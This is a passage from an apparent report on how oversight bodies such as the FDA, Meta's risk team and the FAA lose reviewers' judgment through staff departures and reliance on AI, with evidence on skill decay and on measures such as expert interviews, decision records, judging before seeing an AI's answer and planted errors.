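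The first and last rows come from The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, and the middle row comes from Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. Like Endpoints, *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) reports that the agency met nearly all its deadlines for novel products. An analysis of approved drugs omits any drug still awaiting a decision after its deadline, so it will tend to make the agency look more punctual than an analysis of all decisions that were due. The FDA may also have kept its most prominent reviews on schedule and let others run late.

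Earlier research suggests that a large loss of staff should slow reviews down. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of that research, cites one study in which more staff led to faster decisions after 1992 and another that linked a higher workload to longer reviews. The slowdown was therefore surprisingly small. Elsa may have made up for some of the missing people, the remaining staff may have worked longer hours, or they may have checked less. The published figures can't separate these explanations, which have very different implications for patients.

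The only reported signs of declining quality come from companies. In November 2025, eight leaders of companies and institutions with products in clinical trials told BioCentury that departures were slowing their contacts with the FDA and that its advice on early and middle stages of development had become less useful (*FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight*, 2025). Companies benefit from quick, predictable reviews and may find a reviewer who asks awkward questions unhelpful. But their complaint is consistent with a loss of tacit knowledge, because a company with an unusual early-stage product needs advice on questions that written guidance doesn't yet cover.

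Approval rates show little sign of a change in standards. The investment bank Jefferies found that approvals and rejections in 2025 were in line with earlier years. RBC saw more rejections in the third quarter, but attributed the delays to staff shortages and other disruptions rather than to a stricter or more lenient policy. If reviewers overlooked a rare side effect in 2025, it may take years to appear.

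Departures also made the FDA's performance harder to measure. For fiscal year 2025, its animal drug program had official figures only up to 7 September, because of staff departures and trouble with its reporting system. The agency also published an outside assessment of its hiring and retention almost two months late, which it blamed on unexpected staff departures.

### Other explanations at the FDA

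Many other things changed at the agency in the same months. RBC linked the third-quarter delays to leadership turnover and an inspection backlog as well as short-staffing, and warned that the government shutdown then under way might worsen these problems. Factory problems, which more experienced reviewers would not have prevented, accounted for about 40 percent of rejections in 2025, up from about 29 percent in 2024. Several recent rejections involved a single plant in Indiana.

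The FDA layoffs hit support and policy staff much harder than reviewers, so a review may have been late because nobody was left to arrange a meeting or prepare a document. The agency also had to postpone a public workshop on manufacturing because the original speakers and policy staff had lost their jobs or left. Rehiring could fix these losses faster than it could restore the judgment of experienced reviewers.

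New policies also affected review speed. In June 2025 the FDA launched a voucher program that promised some companies a decision within one or two months. It had quietly shelved the program by November 2026, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). Changes of leadership can also alter decisions, even if every reviewer stays, and the agency still had no permanent head in December 2026, when Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

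A comparison between review divisions could help separate these causes. In RBC's October analysis, drugs for blood and hormonal disorders had the most delays, while results for cancer, heart and eye drugs stayed stable or improved. All the divisions had the same commissioner and hiring pause, and access to the same AI tool. If the divisions with the most delays had also lost the largest number of experienced reviewers, that would be good evidence that the departures mattered, but the FDA's public staffing tables don't break departures down by division or length of service.

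### Accountants who lost their software

The accounting case involved the loss of software rather than staff. In 2018, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues described a group of accountants who had continuously used an automated system (ordinary software, not AI) for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, Lenharo reports.

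Staff at an accounting firm lost skills while relying on software that followed fixed rules, probably in part because its output was usually right. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023), a case study of the firm, proposes that growing reliance on automation made both the staff and the firm complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, made less effort to maintain their skills and checked its results less carefully. As their skills eroded, they had to rely on the software even more.

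The explanation extends Bainbridge's argument to managers. Accountants need time to do some of the work by hand to keep their skills, and a firm that has stopped worrying about those skills will not provide it. The researchers also found that neither workers nor managers may notice the erosion while the software is running. An audit team could have the same experience if its AI vendor went out of business or a court barred it from using the tool.

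The case can't show how much skill each person lost, because nobody tested the accountants before they started using the software. In a firm that has used a system for over ten years, some employees may never have learned to do the work without it (never-skilling), rather than forgotten how. Accounting rules and procedures can also change in ten years, so some of what people once knew might no longer have been useful.

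### Risk reviews at Meta

Employees at Meta reviewed new features for risks such as privacy violations or harm to children, and could require changes before launch. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

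Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human expertise for new and complex issues. The documents NPR had seen suggested that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 the company cut jobs in its risk organization. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of privacy and compliance in its products, told employees that Meta needed fewer people in some roles because automated checks had replaced much of the manual review.

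This change goes further than the FDA's, because routine cases no longer have any reviewer. The product team answers the questionnaire and then carries out the requirements. Its members know the feature better than any outsider, but they also want to launch it, and they may not recognize the privacy risks they should mention in their answers.

Meta's distinction between low-risk and complex cases is reasonable in principle, and automated checks can apply the same rule every time, but sorting the cases also takes judgment. Frances Kelsey was given the thalidomide application because her supervisors thought it looked easy, so a system that sorted applications by apparent difficulty would have classified it as routine.

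These reports describe what Meta changed, but not how the changes affected the quality of its reviews. If more harmful features reached users afterwards, the cause could be the automated decisions or a general push to launch products faster. If fewer did, the public couldn't tell whether the system had caught them or teams had stopped proposing them. Meta could check the quality of the automated decisions by having experienced reviewers judge a random sample of the cases without seeing what the system decided.

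### The regulator's engineers and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in 2017.

The New York Times reported in July 2019 that two of the most seasoned engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing had left midway through the development of the 737 Max. They had a combined 50 years of experience and had grown frustrated with work they saw as mostly paperwork. One of their replacements had little experience with flight controls, and the other was a new hire who had finished a master's degree three years earlier. Colleagues doubted that the replacements were equipped to find problems in a system as complex as MCAS.

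Under a long-standing arrangement, the FAA delegated many safety checks to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Its engineers decided which checks to keep and which to hand over. No AI was involved, but this is much like deciding which parts of a file to leave to an AI tool, and it requires enough knowledge to see where the danger might be.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, published its findings on the certification in October 2019. It concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel recommended reviewing staffing in the FAA office that oversees Boeing to ensure it had enough experienced specialists. It also wrote that a lack of experienced engineers should not limit the FAA's ability to keep a decision rather than delegate it.

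The panel also gave reasons to doubt that veterans would have prevented the crashes. Boeing's documents did not present MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The company made the software more powerful during development without fully updating the material it gave the regulator, and even an expert can't assess an unreported change. The panel found signs that Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA had faced undue pressure. An experienced engineer might have asked how much the software could move the tail, and whether that had changed since the last document. But reviewers may have failed to ask because they were inexperienced or because Boeing gave them little reason to, and the panel's findings fit either explanation.

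### Designers and makers of nuclear weapons

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1995 paper by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, draws largely on interviews with people from the American weapons laboratories. The weapons designers used computer models and written theory, but they also depended on judgment they had developed by designing weapons and seeing them tested. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nobody designed new weapons, this judgment would disappear as the designers retired, and later generations would have to reinvent part of the technology.

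They supported the argument with history. Most countries that built their first bomb after the United States took longer than the original wartime project, even though they knew a bomb was possible and some had detailed information about the American design. Having less money and fewer scientists could also explain this, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A plant in Tennessee made a material code-named Fogbank for warheads until 1989. When the government wanted to refurbish those warheads in the 2000s, it had to make Fogbank again. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process existed and that almost all the staff with expertise in it had retired or left. Problems making Fogbank added $69 million to the program's cost and delayed it by at least a year.

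A new facility, the surviving records and a modern version of the process took the veterans' place. At first the new Fogbank did not come out right. An article in a Los Alamos journal that year explained that the material needed an impurity found in one of the original ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, and the modern process removed it by cleaning the ingredient better.

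So the veterans could not have written this down or explained it to a successor, because nobody understood why their routine worked. A change that looked like an improvement then broke it. Oversight bodies may have similar routines. Suppose reviewers at an agency always type the main safety figures into their own spreadsheet. An AI tool that fills in the spreadsheet would seem to save time without any downside, but typing the figures by hand may have been how reviewers noticed the odd ones.

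The departures were only part of the cause. The plant, equipment and raw materials had all changed, and the old workers might have struggled with them as well. The engineers could also see that something was missing by comparing each new batch with the old material, while reviewers have no similar check to reveal a problem they missed.

### From a mechanism to a frequency

These cases can show that a mechanism exists. The accountants could not do tasks that their profession considers routine, and the Los Alamos team traced its problem to a particular step. The ambulance and aircraft records show how quickly experience loses its value, but they lack this kind of detail about what the departing people knew.

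These cases can't show how often losing experienced reviewers leads to bad decisions, because most of the cases became known only after something went wrong. Suppose 100 oversight bodies lose a third of their veterans, and five later make a mistake serious enough to cause an investigation. Anyone who reads the five reports will learn a lot about how review can fail but nothing about the other 95 bodies, some of which will have coped well while others made mistakes that nobody has noticed.

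The FDA is an exception. Analysts and journalists began following its reviews because experienced reviewers left, before anyone knew how the reviews would turn out. Its results should therefore be more informative than those of a case chosen because it ended badly. The most useful comparison would be how many drugs approved before and after 2025 later needed a new safety warning or left the market. This will take several years and would have to account for any change in the kinds of drugs companies submitted.

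## Surveys and interviews on whether people notice their skill fading

An oversight body could ask its reviewers whether their judgment is slipping, rather than wait years for a missed side effect to appear. Asking takes little effort, and reviewers know things about their daily work that no record shows. But their answers help only if people notice when they are losing a skill, and the few studies that compare people's views of their own skill with test results suggest that they notice only part of the loss.

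### What 30 pilots thought of their own flying

In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Michael Gillen, an Airbus captain at a US airline, compared pilots' opinions of their instrument flying with their grades in a simulator. During their regular refresher training, 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without a briefing, using only the basic instruments. An examiner graded them from 1 to 5, where a 4 met the standard for a US airline transport license and a 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected.

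The pilots' average grade was below 4 on every maneuver, ranging from less than 2.4 for holding (flying a set pattern while waiting) to 3.2 for takeoffs. Yet all 30 pilots agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a takeoff, an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach using only the basic instruments. Gillen concludes that they had a false sense of confidence.

Most of the pilots knew that their skills had faded. About 24 of the 30 agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined. They had also said that they could fly the maneuvers, but this didn't mean they expected to meet the license standard, and a pilot who earns a 3 has flown the maneuver, though not very well. The statement about the maneuvers also left out holding, where they did worst. They probably underestimated how much their skills had faded, but Gillen did not ask them to predict their grades.

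The answers also did little to identify the pilots who most needed practice, because according to Gillen they did not correlate with the grades. An airline that retested only the pilots who reported a decline would have retested four out of five, and might still have missed some of the weakest. But with 30 pilots giving such similar answers, the study could have detected only a strong correlation.

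### What doctors and nurses worry about

In June 2026, Lenharo reported that 77 percent of US physicians and 70 percent of nurses were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses that March. However, the survey asked how concerned they were about "deskilling", and many may have been thinking of their profession rather than themselves. It also put the question to patients, and 68 percent of them were concerned even though they have no clinical skills to lose.

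Many of the doctors also had little time to notice a loss. The share of doctors who said they had never used AI at work fell from 43 percent in the previous year's survey to 9 percent in 2026. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference that clinicians use to check AI answers.

In the same survey, 73 percent of the doctors and nurses were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Since 74 percent were concerned about deskilling, at least 47 percent must have worried about skill loss while still trusting their own skill, as the pilots did.

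Other surveys suggest that much of the worry is about younger colleagues. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88 percent of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and those with less than ten years in practice were more concerned. eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* adds that 70 percent were very or somewhat concerned about today's medical students and residents. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports similar concern about newer employees in a November survey.

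*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) surveyed specialists who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as flexible cameras. Of the 150 invited, 118 responded, from ten countries. More were concerned about trainees never acquiring skills (never-skilling, 83 percent) than about doctors losing them (deskilling, 73 percent). Marchi and Corbetta stress that they measured perceptions, not performance. Most respondents worked where AI was still rare in their field, so their concerns were predictions rather than observations.

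Only 38 percent of the specialists knew the term automation bias. Once the questionnaire had defined it, 81 percent agreed that it mattered in their work. Marchi and Corbetta take this as a sign that doctors sense the danger but lack the vocabulary to discuss it. The 81 percent could also reflect a habit of agreeing with the questionnaire, because 70 to 89 percent agreed with each of the other statements.

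The table compares what these surveys asked. It includes a 1998 survey of Australian pilots that Gillen cites.

| Survey | What people were asked about | Share who agreed or were concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Australian pilots, 1998 | A decline in their own manual flying since moving to advanced aircraft | 43% |
| Gillen | A decline in their own basic instrument skills | 79% |
| Wolters Kluwer | "Deskilling" | 77% of doctors, 70% of nurses, 68% of patients |
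| American Medical Association | Skill loss | 88%, including the mildly concerned |
| Marchi and Corbetta | Doctors losing skills through routine use of AI | 73% |
| Marchi and Corbetta | Trainees failing to develop skills | 83% |

Only the surveys of pilots asked people whether they had noticed their own skills fading. The health surveys show widespread concern, which may make it easier to get support for testing. In the pulmonology survey, 78 percent of respondents wanted hospitals to monitor doctors' performance over time after introducing AI. But a hospital can't tell from these figures whether its own doctors' skills have declined.

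Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) report similar findings in *From resistance to reliance*, based on interviews with 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich who had experience with AI. Seven raised the risk of depending on it too much, usually as something that might happen in the future. One instead expected that trying to catch the system's mistakes would make them more alert.

### How developers check an AI agent's work

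People may find it easier to describe what they do than to judge how good they are at it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise AI agents that write code. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

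The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They agreed on a plan with it, divided the work into small pieces and set limits, such as files it must never delete. They rarely watched while it worked. They did most of the checking afterwards, which was hard because they had not written the code. One developer spent quite a while on a change as small as a font size. When they asked the agent to fix something, they had to review everything again because it might have changed other parts.

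To keep up, they used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated code as correct if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

The developers checked code more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is a sensible way to divide limited time. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

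Two of the shortcuts are risky for an oversight body. Relying on passing tests would have missed the silent defects in the programming experiment described earlier, where programmers were usually confident in code that was still wrong. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects means checking least where the reviewer is least able to notice an error. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A novice who reads an AI's analysis of an unfamiliar kind of drug trial could likewise say truthfully that he had checked all of it, even if he could not have noticed an error.

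The developers were fairly open about these habits, which suggests that interviews can reveal how people check AI work. But the researchers did not watch the developers work. The developers were also heavy users who gave agents fairly small tasks. Reviewers who give agents longer tasks might have to watch them more closely, or might skip more checks.

*Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a Microsoft survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, found that many had become reluctant to do tasks by hand. One said of reading résumés, "I'm not going to read that." Some junior recruiters were afraid of parts of the job or felt unable to do them. A manager could learn more from such remarks than from recruiters' ratings of their own skill.

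### Why AI could hide a loss of skill

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* why people might not notice that they are getting worse. A surgeon who stops operating for a year knows she is out of practice, but one who operates every week with an AI assistant does not feel out of practice, even if the assistant now makes some of the decisions she used to make. Because her operations still go well, she has no reason to doubt her skill, and she would find out that it had faded only if she had to operate without the AI.

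They expect learners to have the same problem. A trainee who gets good results with AI may overestimate how well he understands the task. He may also believe he has considered every possibility when he has considered only those the AI suggested.

Macnamara and colleagues report no data of their own for this argument, and in 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. They reasoned from studies of ordinary automation, including the one in which Boeing 747 pilots flew well by hand but lost track of where they were. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument.

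The best-supported claim is that good work with AI can hide weak skills. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved the juniors' drafts more than the seniors', but the juniors showed no average gain on a later task without AI.

Evidence on whether people notice their skill fading is mixed. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Against Deskilling* that the Turkish students who did worse on their mathematics exam after practicing with an ordinary chatbot did not recognize the decline. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which AI raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four. They were working with AI, so the experiment doesn't show what they believed about their unaided skill.

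In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 adults practiced fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant, and then predicted how many of six problems they would solve without AI. People who had used the assistant were not significantly worse at predicting their scores than people who had practiced alone. Those who felt more confident about working without AI did better on the test.

This is some evidence against the argument, but the study made it easy for participants to judge their own performance. They saw the correct solution after every practice problem, so they could track how they were doing, which reviewers can rarely do. The people with AI also scored only slightly lower on the test than those without it (62 percent compared with 65). That difference could be due to chance, so there may have been no loss for them to notice.

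None of these experiments followed experts who had used AI for years and compared what they believed about their unaided skill with how they performed. Gillen's pilots are the closest case, and most of them reported a decline. But they used ordinary automation, and pilots must regularly fly in a simulator, which may remind them of what they can no longer do well. Reviewers who never work without AI get no such reminder, so they may be less aware of losing skill than the pilots were.

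### Using reviewers' answers to decide what to test

Gillen's results suggest that organizations should ask people which tasks they no longer practice, rather than how good they are. Pilots did worst at holding patterns, which they rarely or never fly on basic instruments, and best at takeoffs, where they typically use those instruments. More than three-quarters of the pilots said they often practiced their basic instrument skills, so a general question about practice would have missed this weakness, while a question about each task could have revealed it.

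An oversight body could ask its reviewers when they last built a safety table or drafted an objection without AI, which parts of a file they now skim, and what they would find hard without the tool. It should compare their answers with the tool's usage records where possible. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people used AI for simple tasks more often than people predicted, and that using it made them more likely to overestimate how much time and effort it saved.

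Reviewers also have reasons not to be frank. Someone who struggles without AI may hide it for fear of losing their job, while someone who dislikes the tool may exaggerate the harm it does. Anonymous answers would reduce both problems. The organization then couldn't tell which reviewers needed practice, but it could still see which tasks to test.

Suppose 25 of an organization's 40 reviewers say they no longer check the AI's count of patients who dropped out of a trial, and all 40 say their judgment is as good as ever. The organization can plant errors in that count to test whether reviewers catch them. The test is still needed despite the reviewers' confidence, because those who have stopped checking the count would not know how many mistakes they had missed.

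## Ways to keep and pass on reviewers' judgment

An oversight body can plant errors to find out which skills its reviewers are losing, but it needs other measures to repair those weaknesses. It can try to collect what veterans know before they leave, have novices work beside them, and arrange daily work so that the remaining staff keep using their own judgment. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from medicine, aviation and online experiments, and some of the most popular ideas have hardly been tested.

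### Interviewing veterans about how they decide

Experts who explain their work leave out much of it without noticing. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. They compared what the experts said with a list of 46 steps they had made with the help of three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions.

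Cognitive task analysis is a group of interview methods for recovering such steps. When the same three experts described the operation in an interview, they named 44 percent of the steps unprompted and 66 percent after structured questions, so one interview with one veteran is not enough. If each expert's omissions were unrelated to the others', interviewing three experts would recover about 96 percent of the steps. But experts probably tend to omit the same steps, because they no longer think about them.

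*Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Interviewers watch several experts at work and ask them about the order of the steps, the decisions they must make, their reasons, and the common pitfalls and remedies. The experts then agree on a final version. For *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers used video clips to jog the memory of nine specialists in heart bypass operations, and identified 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. An oversight body could use a closed file in the same way. The interviewer would stop at each document and ask an experienced reviewer what stood out, what she had expected to find, and what a beginner would have overlooked.

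Training built on such interviews seems to work well for people who already know the basics. Edwards and colleagues reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants. Surgical trainees who had this training scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge than those trained conventionally, so the average trainee who had it would outscore about 91 percent of the conventional group. The gain in technical performance was larger, at 2.06 standard deviations. Effects this large in small studies are often overestimates, and *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a separate meta-analysis with a more modest figure of 0.87.

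Medical students gained much less. Neither of two trials found a significant difference in their technical performance after the two kinds of training. Edwards and colleagues suggest that people need some experience of surgery before they can use what the experts say. If the same holds for review, a body that hires complete beginners should let them handle some files before it teaches them from interviews with veteran reviewers.

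The main requirement is experts' time. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends three to six months for an analysis, typically with more than 15 experts. A body whose five experienced reviewers leave next month can't do that, but it could interview all five about one difficult judgment, such as how long a drug company must follow its patients. The most likely way to fail is to wait until reviewers resign, when they have little time left and may have little interest in helping.

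### Letting an AI study what veterans wrote

An AI can also look for patterns in experts' past work, so the experts don't have to explain themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 online math lessons. Each contained a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The model turned these into a list of steps for answering pupils. The researchers then gave people who had never tutored math either this list, guidance from earlier interviews with four expert tutors, or no guidance.

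Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale. Those with the interview guidance scored 0.43 below, while those with the AI's list did about as well as the experts. When the AI wrote guidance without seeing the experts' replies, novices did no better than with the interview guidance.

The result has limited relevance to review. Replies based on the AI's list were more caring than those based on the interviews, but not significantly more useful. The AI had identified experts' habit of acknowledging a pupil's effort and ending with encouragement, which the interview guidance mentioned only among many other options. GPT-4o also scored the replies. The experiment suggests that an AI can find habits that experts forget to mention, such as wording a request so that an applicant can't answer only half of it, but it doesn't show that novices would learn to notice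 a missing side effect.

To copy the method, an oversight body would need paired examples of novice and expert work on the same problem. Experienced reviewers could create these before they leave by rewriting short passages from novices' drafts. At 15 minutes each, 320 passages would take 80 hours.

Other systems gather knowledge by interviewing staff. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an AI agent interviewed simulated employees and recovered 94.9 percent of the information the researchers had spread among them. Simulated employees can state whatever they know, so the study tested whether the agent could collect scattered facts rather than draw out tacit knowledge. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes an experimental system for the energy sector that would let staff query an expert's recorded knowledge, and proposes a way to evaluate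 the system.

### Recording reasons and rejected options

If a veteran reviewer considers a doubt and drops it without writing it down, neither an AI nor a successor can learn from it. Reviewers can preserve such doubts in a decision record, a short note written at the time in which they state what they decided and why, which options they rejected, and what evidence would have changed their mind. For example, a reviewer might tell a drug company in a formal letter only that the data on long-term safety are insufficient. In the decision record, the reviewer could add that they had considered accepting a smaller study but decided against it because the company had been slow to report an earlier side effect.

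Gaube and colleagues' 2026 template for planning human oversight of AI includes a place for organizations to record the reasons for decisions so that others can audit them. The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they used it to identify that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. They did not measure whether using the template or writing down reasons helps anyone catch more errors, so the case for decision records rests mainly on reasoning.

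Records take less time than interviews. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes recording each of 100 decisions a year uses 25 hours, about three working days. But the surgeons' omissions suggest that even a conscientious reviewer will leave out many of the cues behind a decision. Reviewers may also leave out their doubts if they expect a company's lawyers to read the record. And if a busy reviewer asks an AI to write the reasons, the record will contain a plausible argument that the reviewer didn't use to make the decision.

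### Working live cases beside a veteran

Novices who work on the same cases as veterans can pick up some of what the veterans can't explain. An oversight body could arrange this in stages before a veteran leaves. At first the novice and the veteran would each write down their concerns about a file and compare them. Later the novice would run the review and the veteran would check it, until the novice needed little correction.

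Putting juniors in the same room as experienced reviewers may not be enough to teach them judgment. Matthew Beane found a similar problem when he studied how surgeons learn to operate with robots. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he observed robotic and traditional surgery at five hospitals over two years and conducted interviews at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees take part and gradually do more. A surgeon at a robot's console can control the instruments alone, so trainees spent much of their time watching, and only a minority became competent.

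Those who did had largely found their own ways to learn. They specialized in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training, and rehearsed with simulators and videos. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although hospital rules and professional norms called for more. Beane's observations show that a training program can officially continue after the work no longer gives trainees anything to do. They can't show how much each of the trainees' methods helped, and those who sought out extra practice may have been unusually motivated.

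In the same way, AI can leave junior reviewers watching instead of reviewing. To prevent this, the oversight body has to give them real parts of the review to do, even when an experienced reviewer using AI could finish those parts sooner.

*Radiology AI training and assessment* (Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ways of protecting this practice in radiology. Hospitals could set aside some X-rays for trainees to read without AI, or hide the AI's output from trainees until they qualify to report on their own. Both ideas are untested. The first would also leave some patients' X-rays without an AI check, which raises an ethical problem if the AI would have caught something. An oversight body could avoid this problem by running the AI after the junior and the experienced reviewer have finished their reviews.

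Agarwal and colleagues also worry that AI will sort the X-rays before trainees see them and so distort their idea of what is normal. If an oversight body lets AI clear the simple files and gives novices only the unusual ones, they may never learn what a good file looks like.

Overlap takes up veterans' time while they still have files of their own. A veteran who spends one day a week with a novice gives up a fifth of her capacity, and those days are tempting to cancel when a backlog builds up. How long the overlap should last is uncertain, but the new university lecturers mentioned earlier were thought to need at least three semesters to master a course, so a two-week handover is probably far too short.

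### Judging first, then seeing the AI's answer

Some measures are meant to protect the judgment of people who already use AI. One of the simplest is to have reviewers write down their own conclusion before they see the AI's, and then decide whether to change it. Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing functions because they make people stop and think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately, while others had to answer first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

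When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time. With the three forcing designs combined, people found it 27 percent of the time, with no significant difference among the designs. People with no AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same questions. So even with the forcing designs, many people accepted the AI's wrong suggestions and made mistakes they would probably have avoided alone. Over all questions, counting those where the AI was right, people did as well with the forcing designs as when they saw the suggestion at once.

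Two experiments with professionals found smaller effects. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with an AI tool that flagged possible findings. Eight made a provisional diagnosis before they saw the flags, and 11 saw the flags immediately. Those who diagnosed first revised only 5 percent of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were overall.

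Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US doctors to consult a version of GPT-4 before or after forming their own opinion on written cases. Doctors who judged first raised their scores from 75 to 82 percent after seeing the AI's analysis, while those who started with the AI scored 85 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better, by about nine percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored close to 90 percent, so following it was usually a good idea. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which group would have caught more.

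| Experiment and measure | AI shown at once | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% (three forcing designs combined) |
| *Who Goes First?*: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| *Who Goes First?*: accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| *Who Goes First?*: median time per image | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Everett and colleagues: overall score | 85% | 82% |
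| Everett and colleagues: average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The accuracy figures from *Who Goes First?* cover only findings on which experts seldom disagree, and the differences are within the margin of error. Suppose the differences are real and an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 findings. Judging first would prevent 2 mistakes on those 50 but add 19 on the other 950. That would be worthwhile only if accepting an AI error did about ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. This may be true of a hidden danger in a drug application, but probably not of a formatting problem, so a body could require judging first only for the decisions that matter most.

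The added time looks modest. Neither difference in the table is statistically significant, although the one in Everett and colleagues' trial grew to 92 seconds per case, or 15 percent, when they excluded six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to judge first. Those six had not followed the procedure, and some had pasted only the case into the AI, without their own answers. In an office with deadlines and no facilitator watching, more people would probably skip steps.

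People also tend to dislike being slowed down. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, those who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey could lead managers to drop the design that works best. Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three of them did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

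Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but they saw signs that the answer influenced it anyway. A reviewer who pastes her conclusion into a chatbot may get her own opinion back and take it for confirmation. It is safer to store the reviewer's first judgment where the AI can't access it.

### Planting errors in the live workload

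Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, which makes it hard to stay alert for one. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects they were searching for when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

Threat image projection software makes threats less rare by inserting artificial images of weapons or bombs into the X-rays of real passengers' bags. The screener then sees a message saying either that the threat he caught was artificial or that he missed one. This gives screeners quick feedback, which their normal work almost never provides, and gives managers a record of how many threats screeners catch.

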